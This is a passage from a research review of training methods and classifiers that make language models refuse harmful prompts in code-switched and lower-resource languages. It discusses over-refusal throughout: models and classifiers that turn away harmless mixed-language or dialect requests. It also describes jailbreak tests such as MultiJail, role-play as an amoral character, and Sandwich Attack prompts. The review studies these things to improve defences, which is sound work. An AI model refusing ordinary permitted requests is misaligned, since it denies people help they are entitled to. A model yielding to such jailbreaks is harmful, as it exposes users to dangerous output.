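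The result for mixed prompts is more promising, because the attack success rate fell by 3.4 points even though comprehension rose by 5.1. The harmful share of relevant responses (attack success divided by comprehension) was 48% after ordinary text and 41% after the curriculum. For Korean prompts, the shares were 41% and 39%, respectively.

However, the mixed prompts closely resemble the training text. GPT-4o generated the training mixtures from a slightly edited version of the instruction used to create CSRT, and the curriculum model was trained on a billion tokens of these Korean-English mixtures. The model may only have become better at processing GPT-4o's style of code-switching. The Korean prompts are a better test of whether the training carried over to ordinary Korean, and the improvement on those was tiny.

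The scoring adds more uncertainty. The refusal and attack success rates for Korean add up to more than 106%, so some responses counted as both, as in the CSRT study. A change of 0.7 points in attack success could reflect a few borderline grades. No human checked the grades in this test, and the researchers' earlier check on GPT-4o covered mostly English responses. The judge's instructions also define a refusal by stock phrases such as "I cannot assist with you", but models answering in Korean often decline less directly. If the curriculum taught the model to write more natural Korean, the judge might have missed some of its refusals.

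Yoo and colleagues report no scores for harmless requests in this test. Refusals rose so little that over-refusal is unlikely to have increased much, but the published figures can't rule that out.

The most serious omission is a score for Qwen 2 before any further training. The table only compares two kinds of training with each other, so both models may refuse more Korean prompts than the original did, or both may refuse fewer. If both refuse fewer, the curriculum would have reduced safety, though slightly less than ordinary text did.

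### No lessons in refusal

For the mixed stages of training, Yoo and colleagues used Korean-English sentence pairs, many matched automatically from web pages, along with everyday and colloquial sentences from AI Hub, a public Korean data platform. The single-language text came from AI Hub and from Dolma, an open collection of English text. None of these sources is a safety dataset, although web text inevitably includes some unpleasant material. The researchers describe no step that added harmful requests or refusals, and they left instruction tuning (training on requests paired with good responses) to future work.

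The starting model refuses 82% of harmful English prompts, so it must have learned to refuse before the experiment. The paper identifies it only as Qwen 2, a name that covers both a base version and one that its developers trained to follow instructions.

Any improvement in Korean refusals would have to transfer from English. The proposed mechanism is that mixed text puts Korean and English words with the same meaning in the same contexts, so harmful Korean requests come to look more like the English requests the model has learned to refuse.

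The researchers did find that knowledge carried over in roughly this way. They gave the 7-billion-parameter model the same exam questions in both languages. The share it answered correctly in English but not in Korean was 26.7% before further training, 22.4% after training on ordinary text and 20.6% after the curriculum. Ordinary text therefore accounts for about 70% of the total reduction.

The same count would be useful for refusals. If English refusals carry over, there should be fewer prompts that the model refuses in English but answers in Korean. The published averages don't show whether this happened, because a model could reach the same Korean average by refusing a different set of prompts.

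### Would any Korean text have done the same?

The improvement might come from training on more Korean in any form, not from mixing languages. The comparison with ordinary text tests this, since both models trained on Korean but only one trained on code-switched text. If the comparison is fair, mixing accounts for the 1.3-point difference between them in refusal on Korean prompts. Any improvement over the original Qwen 2 beyond that would be due to something that ordinary text also provides.

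The comparison may be unfair because the two models may have trained on different amounts of text. The set-up description gives three billion tokens for the curriculum but no total for the ordinary-text model. If that model trained only on an equivalent of the single-language stage, the curriculum model trained on three times as much text. The share of Korean is less of a concern. Judging by the length of the stretches in each language, the word-level text is about two-thirds Korean, which makes the whole curriculum about 55% Korean, compared with 50% for ordinary text.

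Two other experiments by Yoo and colleagues suggest that the amount of Korean does matter. In one, they increased the single-language text from one billion to eight billion tokens and kept the amount of mixed text the same. As the single-language text grew, the curriculum's lead on Korean exam questions shrank, but its smaller lead in English did not. Mixed text seems to partly replace single-language Korean text, and to help most where single-language text is scarce.

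In the other experiment, GPT-4o wrote the word-level text with English grammar and Korean insertions instead of the reverse. The score on Korean exam questions fell from 49.4% to 43.6%, which removed more than half of the advantage over ordinary text (38.9%). Yoo and colleagues attribute this to fewer switches and shorter Korean stretches. But those differences were small, with 4.6 switches instead of 5.3 and stretches of 3.8 words instead of 4.1, so the choice of which language supplies the grammar may itself affect the score. Neither experiment measured refusal.

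The rival explanation also assumes that more Korean makes a model safer, which other research gives reason to doubt. In *Layer-wise Swapping for Generalizable Multilingual Safety*, Shin and Hwang (2026) fine-tuned two models on ordinary Korean instructions with no safety examples. On Korean MultiJail prompts, unsafe answers rose from 37.8% to 57.9% for Llama 3.1 8B and from 10.7% to 44.6% for Qwen3 8B. A second judge gave similar figures. Fine-tuning in Bengali, Swahili and Telugu caused much smaller increases. For Llama, they used a higher learning rate in Korean than in the other languages, so the training changed the model more. But they trained Qwen3 at the same learning rate in Korean, Bengali and Telugu, and unsafe answers still rose far more in Korean.

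Instruction data may weaken refusal more than the text in the curriculum does, because every instruction example shows the model complying with a request. Still, the result shows why the missing "before" score matters. A developer who adds Korean to a model can't assume that it will refuse as often as it did before.

The effect is also unpredictable. In *The Heterogeneous Safety Impacts of Benign Multilingual Fine-Tuning*, Hawkins, Rawal and colleagues (2026) translated 1,000 harmless English examples into eight languages, not including Korean, and fine-tuned six small models on each version. They then tested the models on 440 harmful prompts in English and in the language of the fine-tuning. Gemma 3 1B complied with many more of the prompts after training in any language except Irish. Qwen3 0.6B complied with fewer after training in any language except Chinese, but it also became less willing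 to answer harmless requests and may simply have deteriorated. After training in Portuguese, Gemma 3 4B complied with four times as many harmful Portuguese prompts as before.

Hawkins and colleagues also compared these changes with changes in exam scores and found no consistent relationship across models. This weakens the argument that better Korean leads to better refusal. The curriculum's large gains on Korean exams are therefore not evidence that even the same model became safer.

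*LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages* (2026), a literature review, describes work by Upadhayay and Behzadan in which fine-tuning on harmless data in new or invented languages weakened safety. According to the review, developers who adapt models to African languages could run into the same problem unless they repeat the safety training.

*Who Bridges Safety?* (2026), which includes Korean in its tests, offers some contrary evidence. It reports that safety data in high-resource languages alone did not reliably protect a model in other languages, and that adding data in those languages made the transfer more stable. In that study, though, the model was still receiving safety data, while the model in the curriculum experiment had only what remained of its earlier training.

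Another, more specific possibility is that the benefit comes from learning which Korean and English words correspond, not from mixing the languages. Each word-level sentence was made from a Korean sentence and its English equivalent, so it contains information about these correspondences that ordinary Korean and English text lacks. If that information explains the benefit, plain translations side by side would work as well.

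The evidence from pretraining is mixed on this. In *Investigating and Scaling up Code-Switching for Multilingual Language Model Pre-Training*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) found that the code-switched text already in web collections is key to models' multilingual ability. *A Two-Way Street* (2026), a survey of work on mixed-language text and speech, cites contrary evidence from Shao and colleagues. When they removed bilingual documents from a model's pretraining text, its translation scores fell by 56%, but almost all of the drop came from losing translated text rather than code-switched text. Their bilingual documents differed from the curriculum's synthetic mixtures, so the two findings may be compatible. The safety test did not address this question for refusal, because it included no model trained on the unmixed sentence pairs.

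### Order or content?

The curriculum trains on mixed-language text and presents it in a particular order, two ideas that could work separately. Yoo and colleagues tested them by training the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen 2 on different parts of the data. Word-level text alone and sentence-level text alone each gave better results than single-language text, and presenting the stages in order improved results further. The researchers conclude from these tests of general ability that both the content and the order help. The safety test compared only the complete curriculum with ordinary text, so it can't separate their effects.

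*Feeding BabyLMs Macaroni* (Rooryck, Cai and colleagues, 2026) tests the same three stages more carefully. The researchers trained very small models, with about 98 million parameters each, from scratch on 100 million words of English, Dutch and Chinese. Some models were trained on documents in their original languages. The others were trained on the same documents after a language model had translated some of the words in one third of them and about half of the sentences in another third. Each version was presented either in random order or in the order of the curriculum, with eight models trained for each combination. The table gives the average scores on a set of language tests.

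| Training text | Random order | Curriculum order |
|---|---|---|
| Original documents | 46.44 | 46.36 |
| Partly code-switched documents | 46.55 | 46.72 |

Combining code-switching with curriculum order gave the highest score, as in the Korean study, but the differences are very small. The only statistically significant one is the 0.36 points between code-switched and original documents when both follow the curriculum order. Putting the code-switched text in that order added 0.17 points, which could be chance. The full curriculum scored 0.28 points higher than original documents in random order, which could also be chance. That last comparison matters most to a developer deciding whether to use the method.

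The case for the order is therefore fairly weak. It did not help with the original documents and may have helped slightly with the mixed ones. But these models are about a fifteenth the size of the smallest one in the Korean study, and they learned three languages at once from very little text. The order might matter more when a large model that already knows English is learning Korean.

The content had a much clearer effect on the models' internal representations. Rooryck and colleagues took 997 sentences with translations and checked whether a model's representation of each sentence was closer to that of its translation than to any other. Between English and Chinese, this was true 61.4% of the time for models trained on the code-switched curriculum and 5.5% of the time for models trained on the original documents in the same order. The gap remained when the researchers pooled the two orderings.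 It also remained after the final stage of single-language text, so the models did not need to keep training on mixed text to preserve the connection. Even words that never appeared as insertions moved closer to their translations.

English and Dutch sentences were already well matched without code-switching, probably because the languages share an alphabet and have many similar words. Korean has its own script, so the Chinese result is more relevant.

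Mixing has to be meaningful to have this effect. When Rooryck and colleagues replaced words at random with unrelated foreign ones, the representations did not move closer together. Fluency seems to matter less. Yoo and colleagues also made a version of their word-level text by swapping random Korean nouns for English ones from a dictionary, which supplied correct translations. The model trained on it scored 49.3% on Korean exam questions, compared with 49.4% for the model trained on GPT-4o's sentences. Dictionary swaps could therefore be useful for languages that GPT-4o writes badly, provided that a decent dictionary exists.

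Code-switching increased the matching of English and Chinese sentences more than tenfold but raised test scores by only a third of a point. A model can therefore connect two languages much more closely without behaving very differently. If refusal works the same way, the curriculum would probably improve refusal in Korean only slightly, even if the proposed mechanism is correct.

Rooryck and colleagues could not test this because their models had no safety training, and so no refusals to carry over. A proper test would try every combination of order and content, as theirs did, but start from a model that already refuses in English. It would also include that model without further training, a version trained on plain translations, and several runs of each.

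### Other languages and replications

Yoo and colleagues also applied the curriculum to Japanese and Indonesian, again with the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen 2. Compared with training on ordinary text in the same language and English, it raised scores on exam questions from 50.1% to 54.3% in Japanese and from 32.6% to 40.5% in Indonesian. Korean had the largest gain, at 10.5 points, so the gains were not consistently larger for lower-resource languages.

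They did not measure refusal in either language, or in Gemma 2, Phi 3.5 or the larger Qwen 2. The claim about language resources and safety therefore rests on one small model and one language besides English. A single language is not enough to test whether resources and safety are linked, and Korean is an awkward choice for the purpose because it is a medium-resource language.

The researchers used Indonesian as their low-resource example, although by some counts it has more web text than Korean. They also tried to imitate scarcity by cutting the whole curriculum to one billion tokens. The model trained on this shorter curriculum scored 42.3% on the Korean exam, compared with 37.7% for ordinary text and 36.4% with no further training. But Qwen 2 had already seen some Korean, so training it on a small Korean sample differs from training it on a language it barely knows. Yoo and colleagues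 acknowledge that languages such as Javanese and Hausa need separate study.

Nobody seems to have repeated the safety test since. *Gradual Code-Switching as Inference-Time Cross-Lingual Representational Alignment for LLMs*, a later paper led by Yoo, lists uses of code-switching at each stage of training. The curriculum is its only example for continued pretraining. Most of the other examples use code-switched text in fine-tuning, where developers can include refusals in the training data.

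## Safety fine-tuning on code-switched harmful and benign prompts

No published study appears to have fine-tuned a language model on synthetic code-switched prompts and then measured its refusals. *LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages* reviews 50 studies and included "code-switching" among its search terms, but the only mixed-language training data in its account of safety methods is in Singlish, an English creole spoken in Singapore. *Code Mixologist* still treats safety training for code-switched text as future work.

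The closest evidence comes from a study that trained a model to refuse toxic requests in Singlish. Other researchers have trained safety classifiers on code-mixed Bangla (Bengali), but these only screen prompts and don't change the model's own refusals.

### Refusal training in Singlish

Singlish takes words and grammar from Chinese languages, Malay and Tamil. In "Why you so kiasu?", for example, "kiasu" is Hokkien for "afraid of losing out", and the verb "are" is left out. Singlish has its own grammar, so speaking it is not quite the same as switching between two languages. A model trained on English can also interpret most of it, which isn't true of a sentence that is half Javanese.

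In *Safe at the Margins*, Lim, Khoo and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned SEA-Lion, a version of Llama 3 8B adapted to Southeast Asian languages that had no explicit safety training. They collected real Singlish from a web forum and Singaporean sections of Reddit, then made prompts by placing each text in conversational templates. Their training sets had 25,000 examples, and the standard mix was half safe and half unsafe prompts. GPT-4o wrote refusals to the unsafe prompts with the help of a list of harmful Singlish terms, while the researchers kept SEA-Lion's original answers to the safe ones.

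The researchers compared three training methods. *Supervised fine-tuning* teaches the model to reproduce a given response. *Direct preference optimisation* (DPO) uses pairs of responses to the same prompt, one preferred and one rejected. *Kahneman-Tversky optimisation* (KTO) needs only single responses, each labelled good or bad. The safe prompts had just one response each, so the researchers could use them in supervised fine-tuning and KTO but not in DPO.

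The table shows results as percentages for 25,000 new prompts from the same collection, again half safe and half unsafe. The toxicity rate is the share of unsafe prompts that drew a toxic reply, according to a classifier built for Singlish.

| Training | Unsafe prompts refused | Toxicity rate | Safe prompts refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9.3 | 50.5 | 0.2 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 98.5 | 9.8 | 1.2 |
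| KTO | 76.5 | 5.5 | 3.4 |
| DPO (unsafe prompts only) | 92.7 | 7.4 | 69.4 |
| Supervised, then KTO | 99.6 | 8.7 | 1.0 |
| Supervised, then KTO (unsafe prompts only) | 99.3 | 8.4 | 30.6 |
| Supervised, then DPO (unsafe prompts only) | 99.4 | 8.1 | 24.0 |

Supervised fine-tuning alone raised refusal of unsafe prompts from 9.3% to 98.5%, with almost no increase in over-refusal. The curriculum, which had no refusals in its training text, achieved a far smaller gain in Korean. After supervised fine-tuning and KTO, the model's scores on a set of general tests were on average only 2.9% lower than before.

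The best combination reduced the toxicity rate from 50.5% to 8.7%, a reduction of 83%. The abstract claims a 99% reduction in toxicity, and the literature review repeats that figure. It better fits the share of unsafe prompts that the model failed to refuse, which fell from 90.7% to 0.4%.

The refusal and toxicity rates after this training add up to more than 108%, so at least 8.3% of unsafe prompts got replies that counted as both refusals and toxic. Nearly all the remaining toxic replies were therefore refusals. They may have repeated the offensive text while declining to help, or the classifier may have flagged them for mentioning the subject. KTO alone had a lower toxicity rate even though the model refused far fewer prompts.

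The main weakness of this experiment as evidence for code-switched training is that SEA-Lion refused hardly anything in Singlish beforehand and had never had explicit safety training in any language. Most of the gain may therefore come from teaching the model to refuse at all. The experiment did not include a second copy trained on the same number of refusals in standard English and tested in Singlish, which would have shown what the Singlish training data added.

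The test prompts were also very similar to the training prompts, and all the unsafe ones concerned toxic content. Lim and colleagues ran one test on other material, machine-generated English statements about minority groups from the ToxiGen dataset. Toxic replies fell from 19.5% to 5.9% after supervised fine-tuning and KTO. But the lowest rate, 4.5%, came from the version that refused 30.6% of safe Singlish prompts. The researchers did not report how often the models refused harmless statements in this test, so some of the improvement could come from over-refusal.

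### What happened without safe prompts

The study's most useful result for anyone planning code-switched training is its comparison of KTO with and without safe prompts. The model refused 1.0% of 12,500 harmless requests when trained with safe prompts and 30.6% when trained without them. It refused unsafe prompts at nearly the same rate in both cases.

The training objective shows why. Let π(y|x) be the probability that the model gives response y to prompt x, and let π₀(y|x) be the same probability before this stage of training. Then

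r(x, y) = log[π(y|x) / π₀(y|x)]

is positive if training has made the response more likely. For each pair of responses, DPO minimises

−log σ(β[r(x, preferred) − r(x, rejected)])

where σ converts any number to one between 0 and 1, and β is a constant. In this experiment, every preferred response was a refusal. Making refusals more likely therefore always reduced the loss, and no example penalised the model for refusing a harmless request.

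KTO's loss decreases when r rises for a good response or falls for a bad one, relative to a reference point. Its training data can therefore include a safe prompt with a single helpful answer. If the model starts to refuse that prompt, the helpful answer becomes less likely, which lowers r and increases the loss.

This advantage comes from having safe prompts, since KTO did no better than DPO without them, although Lim and colleagues attribute it to KTO. A developer could also use safe prompts with DPO by pairing each helpful answer with an unnecessary refusal as the rejected response. These refusals would be easy to produce, even in a lower-resource language.

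After supervised fine-tuning on both safe and unsafe prompts, the model had already learned to tell them apart and refused only 1.2% of the safe ones. Further training on unsafe prompts alone raised that rate to 24.0% with DPO and 30.6% with KTO. A developer who adds code-switched harmful prompts in a late stage of training can't rely on harmless examples from an earlier stage to prevent over-refusal.

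### Why the harmless prompts must also mix languages

Code-switched training can also teach a model to refuse mixed-language prompts whether or not they are harmful. Suppose a developer adds 1,000 harmful prompts that mix Korean and English, each paired with a refusal, to a training set whose harmless prompts are all in one language. Because every mixed prompt in the set is paired with a refusal, the model can fit the data either by recognising harmful requests in mixed text or by refusing all mixed text. Both strategies would score equally well on a test that contains only harmful prompts.

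The next table shows how this could look in a test of 100 harmful and 100 harmless mixed prompts. The numbers are invented.

| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful prompts refused | 60 | 90 |
| Harmless prompts refused | 5 | 40 |
| Difference | 55 | 50 |
| Harmful share of all refusals | 92% | 69% |

The gap between the two refusal rates shrank slightly, and almost a third of the model's refusals were now mistakes. A paper that reported only the first row would miss both changes and describe a large improvement.

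Mistaken refusals would matter more in ordinary use, where most requests are harmless. If 100 of every 10,000 mixed-language requests were harmful, the trained model would refuse 30 more harmful requests and 3,465 more harmless ones. Refusals among the 9,900 harmless requests would rise from 495 to 3,960, affecting people who normally write in two languages.

To see whether the model in this example learned anything about harm, suppose the training only taught it to refuse code-switched text at random. To raise refusal of harmless prompts from 5% to 40%, it would have to refuse about 37% of the prompts it used to answer. The same rate would raise refusal of harmful prompts from 60% to about 75%, so the other 15 points of the increase would need another explanation.

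Lowering the refusal threshold could make a model refuse more harmful prompts without making it better at telling them from harmless ones. Suppose the model gives each prompt a suspicion score and refuses those above a threshold, and the scores for harmful and harmless prompts follow bell curves of equal width. Lowering the threshold until the model refused 40% of harmless prompts would raise refusal of harmful ones to 95%. The actual result was lower, at 90%, which is compatible with a model that learned nothing about harm in mixed text and became slightly worse at recognising it.

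Including harmless mixed-language prompts in the training set keeps the model from learning to refuse text just because it mixes languages. For this to work, the proportion of harmful prompts should be about the same in mixed text as in single-language text. The harmless prompts should also use the same language pairs and come from the same generator as the harmful ones. If GPT-4o writes the harmful mixtures and bilingual people write the harmless ones, the model could learn to refuse GPT-4o's style. Some of the harmless prompts should also resemble harmful ones, because a set of greetings and recipes would only teach the model to refuse anything that sounds dangerous.

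The number of refusals in the training data also matters. *Refuse without Refusal* (2026) trained Llama 3.1 8B on safety sets of different sizes, in an experiment without mixed-language text. It tested the model on harmful requests from AdvBench and on harmless requests from XSTest that look harmful. The table gives the percentage of each that the model answered when the training responses contained only a statement of refusal.

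| Safety examples | Harmful requests answered | Harmless requests answered |
|---|---|---|
| 256 | 3 | 48 |
| 512 | 0 | 32 |
| 1,024 | 1 | 24 |
| 2,048 | 1 | 16 |

The model already refused nearly all the harmful requests after 256 examples. The next 1,800 or so examples mainly made it refuse harmless requests too. When the training responses gave a rationale without stating a refusal, the model still answered 71% of the harmless requests at both 256 and 1,024 examples.

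If a developer adds eight code-switched versions of each of 1,000 harmful prompts, the training set goes from 1,000 refusals to 9,000. Unless the harmless examples grow at the same rate, refusals become a larger share of the set, even if each new prompt is reasonable.

### Preference training on synthetic mixtures

*OLA* (2026) used synthetic code-switched prompts to change a different behaviour, the language in which a model replies. It mixed English and Korean in prompts from a general instruction dataset and produced 1,079 preference pairs. The preferred response was in the language that supplied the prompt's grammar, and the rejected response was not. The paper then used these pairs to train OLMo 3.1, an open model, with DPO.

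The training had the largest effect when the reply was supposed to be in English. It also helped with a language that was not in the training pairs. For English sentences with Chinese insertions, the share of replies in the right language rose from 32.5% to 48.0%.

This suggests that about a thousand synthetic pairs can noticeably change how a model handles mixed prompts. Refusal may be harder to teach this way, because a model can identify the main language of a prompt from its grammar and common words but has to understand a request to judge whether it is harmful. Even on the easier task, the model failed on more than half of the English-Chinese prompts.

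### A classifier trained on three forms of Bangla

Safety classifiers are smaller than language models and take less compute to train, and researchers have trained several on code-switched text. However, a classifier leaves the language model itself unchanged, so the model is no safer against harmful prompts that the classifier misses.

The most informative experiment is by Kabir, Tariquzzaman and colleagues (2026), in *BanglaShield*. They gathered 10,245 Bangla prompts from six sources, including MultiJail, and sorted them into four levels: safe, offensive, harmful and severe. Each prompt appears in Bangla script, in Latin letters ("romanized") and in a code-mixed version. They used 7,172 of the prompts for training.

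To make the code-mixed version, the researchers translated each Bangla prompt into English, Hindi or Urdu, automatically matched the words in the two versions, and replaced some of the Bangla words with their translations. English was the second language for 60% of prompts, Hindi for 25% and Urdu for 15%. On average, this replaced 40% of the words in a test prompt. Nobody checked the results by hand, and the method does not apply the grammatical rules that bilingual speakers follow when they mix languages.

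The classifier is MuRIL, a small model with 237 million parameters, pretrained on Indian languages. Kabir and colleagues fine-tuned it to predict the level, giving extra weight to rarer levels. They also trained separate versions, each on a single form of the text. The table gives each version's *macro-F1*, a score out of 100 that combines missed cases and false alarms for each level, then averages the results over the four levels.

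| Test prompts | Trained on Bangla script | Trained on code-mixed | Trained on romanized | Trained on all three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bangla script | 87.2 | 81.2 | 44.7 | 87.8 |
| Code-mixed | 76.3 | 85.9 | 34.6 | 88.3 |
| Romanized | 39.4 | 42.9 | 80.2 | 84.4 |

Training the classifier on code-mixed text instead of Bangla script improved its score on code-mixed prompts by 9.6 points. It also did fairly well on ordinary Bangla, scoring 81.2, six points lower than when it was trained directly on ordinary Bangla. This is encouraging for code-switched augmentation, but the mixed prompts kept about 60% of the original Bangla words, so the training data still contained plenty of Bangla.

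Neither kind of training helped much with romanized prompts. Many people type Bangla in Latin letters, and a classifier that has learned a word in one script may not recognise it in another. Mixing languages in the training text does not solve this problem unless the text also includes the other script.

Training on all three forms gave the best results throughout, but it also used three times as many examples. Each score comes from a single training run, so the 0.6-point advantage on Bangla script could easily be chance. The 4.2-point gain on romanized text, compared with romanized training alone, is more substantial.

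Kabir and colleagues also had six general language models classify the same prompts. These models labelled 47.0% of unsafe prompts as safe in Bangla script, 49.1% in the code-mixed versions and 63.4% in Latin letters. BanglaShield mislabelled at most 1.0% of unsafe prompts in any form. Much of its lead may come from having trained on prompts from the same six sources, labelled by the same rules.

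A more serious problem is that most of the safe prompts hardly test for false alarms. The researchers found few harmless requests in the existing safety datasets, so they used fixed templates to turn negative product reviews into customer complaints. These complaints make up 576 of the 698 safe prompts in the test set. BanglaShield labelled all of them correctly, and the general models got at least 99% of them right.

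A rule that flagged everything except product complaints would catch every unsafe prompt in this test and wrongly flag only 122 of the 2,049 prompts. BanglaShield learned more than this rule, because it also separated the three unsafe levels. But its near-perfect record on unsafe prompts doesn't show that it would allow a harmless question about medicines or knives in mixed Bangla and English.

Every prompt in the data appears in all three forms with the same label, so the form does not predict the label. This helps keep the classifier from refusing text just because it is mixed. If only the harmful prompts had mixed versions, the classifier could have used the mixing itself as a sign of harm.

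The study also measured the general models' responses without BanglaShield. Three language models judged the responses, with the third settling disagreements. The share of appropriate responses to unsafe prompts averaged 78.3% in Bangla script, 77.0% in code-mixed Bangla, and 68.0% in romanized Bangla (written in Latin letters). Code-mixing lowered the average by only 1.3 percentage points, so training on code-mixed Bangla would improve these models little, and romanized Bangla would be the better target.

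### When a classifier turns away harmless prompts

In *BanglaVeilGuard*, Hassan and Hossain (2026) paid more attention to false alarms. Their training set has 975 unsafe prompts, 436 safe ones and 253 harmless requests on sensitive subjects, so about 41% should receive an answer. The prompts come in six forms: standard Bangla, romanized Bangla, romanized Bangla with English nouns, Bangla script with English nouns, Bangla with spelling errors, and regional dialect.

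The classifier is a simple statistical model that uses short sequences of letters and words as features. It refuses a prompt if the estimated probability of it being unsafe is at least 43%. It also holds back any prompt for which no label has a probability above 55%.

The classifier caught 88.5% of unsafe prompts in the test set, compared with 55.2% for Qwen3Guard and 41.7% for a guard model from Nvidia. It wrongly flagged 20.0% of the harmless prompts, but when Hassan and Hossain used it to screen prompts for four language models, over-refusal reached 39% to 44%. The uncertainty rule probably explains the difference, because users whose prompts are held back get a fixed message instead of an answer.

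Over-refusal was highest for dialect prompts, not mixed-language ones. With the small Bangla model TigerLLM-1B behind the classifier, users would have received a refusal for 61% of harmless prompts in dialect, 35% of those in Bangla script with English nouns, and 33% of those in standard Bangla. The samples were small, with only 17 harmless mixed-language prompts and 28 in dialect, but over-refusal was also highest in dialect for the other three models.

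The source of the prompts might explain this. Most forms are altered versions of the same original prompts, but the dialect prompts came from a hate-speech dataset, where harmless comments may look a lot like hateful ones. The classifier also receives a label for the form of each prompt, so it could learn to treat dialect itself as a sign of harm. The proportion of harmless prompts can't easily explain the result, because it was about 40% in both the dialect part of the test set and the other parts. Matching that proportion across forms is therefore not enough if the harmless examples differ in other ways.

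Hassan and Hossain report that their classifier reduced the attack success rate of Claude Opus 4.8 from 93.8% to 6.3%. The 93.8% figure is not a credible estimate of how often Claude gives harmful answers, because they count any reply to an unsafe prompt as a successful attack unless it contains a recognised refusal or redirection. They also cut off Claude's replies after 128 tokens, which could remove a late refusal. One of their example unsafe prompts asks whether the model has safeguards against attacks that extract its instructions, which is a reasonable question to answer.

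The two Bangla projects differ in which prompts they treat as harmful. Both use XSafety, a multilingual safety dataset. Kabir and colleagues label all of its mental health prompts as harmful. Hassan and Hossain's examples include a request for advice on talking calmly to a friend whose negativity affects the writer's mental state, and they expect a helpful answer. A classifier trained on Kabir and colleagues' labels could therefore count as over-cautious under Hassan and Hossain's, whatever it had learned about mixed language.

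Natural code-switched text may have advantages over synthetic text as training data. According to the literature review, Tan and colleagues trained LionGuard 2, a classifier for Singapore, partly on Singlish, and it outperformed commercial moderation tools across 17 benchmarks. They also found that adding carelessly translated training data made the classifier worse. Kabir and colleagues got good results from synthetic code-switched text, but tested only on more synthetic text of the same kind.

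### Translating instead of training on mixtures

A classifier can also handle mixed-language prompts without training on them. Upadhayay and Behzadan (2025) built *X-Guard*, which translates each prompt into English and then classifies the translation. They fine-tuned a translation model on machine translations of harmful and harmless text to cover 132 languages, and trained a separate 3-billion-parameter model to assess the English. If a prompt switches language between sentences, the system translates the parts one by one.

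X-Guard was tested on 100 prompts in the style of the Sandwich Attack, half of them entirely safe, using Nepali, Persian, Maithili, Arabic and Vietnamese. It labelled 83% correctly, compared with 62% for Llama Guard 3, so mixed-language training data is not necessary to do better on this kind of prompt. The difference is unlikely to be due to chance, but the published accuracy doesn't separate missed attacks from false alarms.

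The approach depends on accurate translation. X-Guard was 97.2% accurate on English text but only 70.4% accurate on the same material across all 132 languages, and the researchers attributed low scores in several languages to translation failures. Splitting a prompt into parts also works only when each part is in one language, so it is unclear how splitting would handle a Korean sentence with English nouns, the kind of mixing that code-switched training is meant to address.

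Developers of other classifiers have used such mixtures for testing. *MrGuard* (2025) combines English with one other language in prompts from MultiJail and XSafety, and describes this as more realistic than mixing ten languages. The same method could produce training data for a language model if developers also included code-switched harmless prompts and kept MultiJail itself for testing.

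## Safety training without code-switching in lower-resource languages

To get a model to refuse harmful requests in Korean or Swahili, developers can train it on requests translated into those languages, without code-switching. Researchers have tried this since 2023, with results ranging from almost no improvement to nearly complete refusal. Code-switched training is worth using only if it beats the best training on translated requests or matches it at lower cost.

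### Self-Defence

Deng and colleagues proposed Self-Defence in the paper that introduced MultiJail. A developer starts with a few English examples. Some pair a harmful request with an explanation of why it is inappropriate, and others pair an ordinary request with a helpful answer. The model writes more examples like these and translates them all into each target language, so nobody has to write any in Bengali or Javanese. The model is then trained on the whole collection.

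The researchers tested the method on ChatGPT with only 50 English pairs, 15 of them harmful, which they translated into MultiJail's nine other languages to make 500 pairs in total. ChatGPT's average unsafe rate outside English fell from 10.2% to 4.0%. When an added instruction told ChatGPT to play an amoral character, the rate fell from 80.9% to 60.0%.

They also varied the share of harmful examples and tested each version on 30 MultiJail prompts per language. To measure the loss of usefulness, they used XNLI, which tests recognition of how two sentences are logically related, and X-CSQA, which tests common sense. The table gives the percentage of safe responses and of correct answers.

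| Harmful share of training data | Safe, plain prompts | Safe, with amoral character | XNLI correct | X-CSQA correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 82.3 | 37.0 | 40.0 | 53.3 |
| 30% | 93.0 | 34.0 | 40.0 | 42.8 |
| 70% | 95.3 | 69.0 | 31.7 | 50.0 |
| 100% | 97.7 | 83.7 | 23.3 | 47.2 |

The main experiment used the 30% mixture, whose harmful examples clearly helped on plain prompts. But on the amoral-character prompts, the model trained on this mixture did no better than one trained only on ordinary conversation. Both did better than the original ChatGPT, whose safe rate on the full dataset was about 18%. The drop from 80.9% to 60.0% may therefore have little to do with the safety examples.

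Usefulness fell as the share of harmful examples in the training data rose. The model trained only on harmful examples scored 23% on XNLI, where guessing among the three possible answers would score 33%. This suggests that it refused some questions or no longer answered in the expected form. Deng and colleagues suspect that the short refusals in the training data partly caused the drop, and suggest using fuller explanations instead.

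Self-Defence was trained and tested in the same ten languages. The paper's results for SeaLLM-v2, a model built for Southeast Asian languages, give some idea of what happens in languages outside the training data. Its unsafe rates were 4% in Thai and 6% in Javanese, both lower than GPT-4's, but 26% in Bengali and 30% in Swahili, which its developers had not targeted. The developers had given the model both extra pretraining and fine-tuning in the Southeast Asian languages, so either could explain the low rates in Thai and Javanese.

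### The Language Barrier

In *The Language Barrier*, Shen, Tan and colleagues (2024) investigated which stage of training matters. They started with the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 before any safety training and translated an English safety dataset into four higher-resource languages (Chinese, Spanish, Portuguese and French) and five lower-resource ones (Hausa, Igbo, Kamba, Urdu and Khalkha Mongolian).

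They trained one model on all ten languages by supervised fine-tuning. They then trained it further by *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), in which a separate reward model scores responses and training makes high-scoring ones more likely. They also tested Meta's chat version of Llama 2.

The harmful rate in this study is the share of relevant responses that are harmful, so irrelevant answers don't lower it. The table gives averages in per cent, with English among the higher-resource languages.

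| Training | Harmful, higher-resource | Harmful, lower-resource | Relevant, higher-resource | Relevant, lower-resource |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 77.4 | 80.4 | 33.0 | 24.8 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 57.4 | 70.6 | 37.8 | 28.2 |
| Fine-tuning, then RLHF | 66.0 | 78.0 | 33.8 | 23.6 |
| Meta's chat version | 35.6 | 57.0 | 90.8 | 36.8 |

Supervised fine-tuning lowered the harmful rate by 20 points in the higher-resource languages and 10 in the lower-resource ones. Adding RLHF undid much of the gain. The reward model seems to be the reason, because in the lower-resource languages it picked the better of two responses only 49% of the time, which is about chance.

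The averages combine results that vary widely by language. After fine-tuning, the harmful rate fell by 20 points in Hausa, 8 in French and 1 in Kamba. Only 28% of lower-resource responses were relevant, so each of these rates also depends on a small part of the output.

The absolute rates also warrant some caution. Of the relevant English responses from Meta's chat version, 30% were harmful, whereas Deng and colleagues found only 0.6% of its English answers unsafe. The two teams used different prompts and judge instructions, but the gap is very large for the same model.

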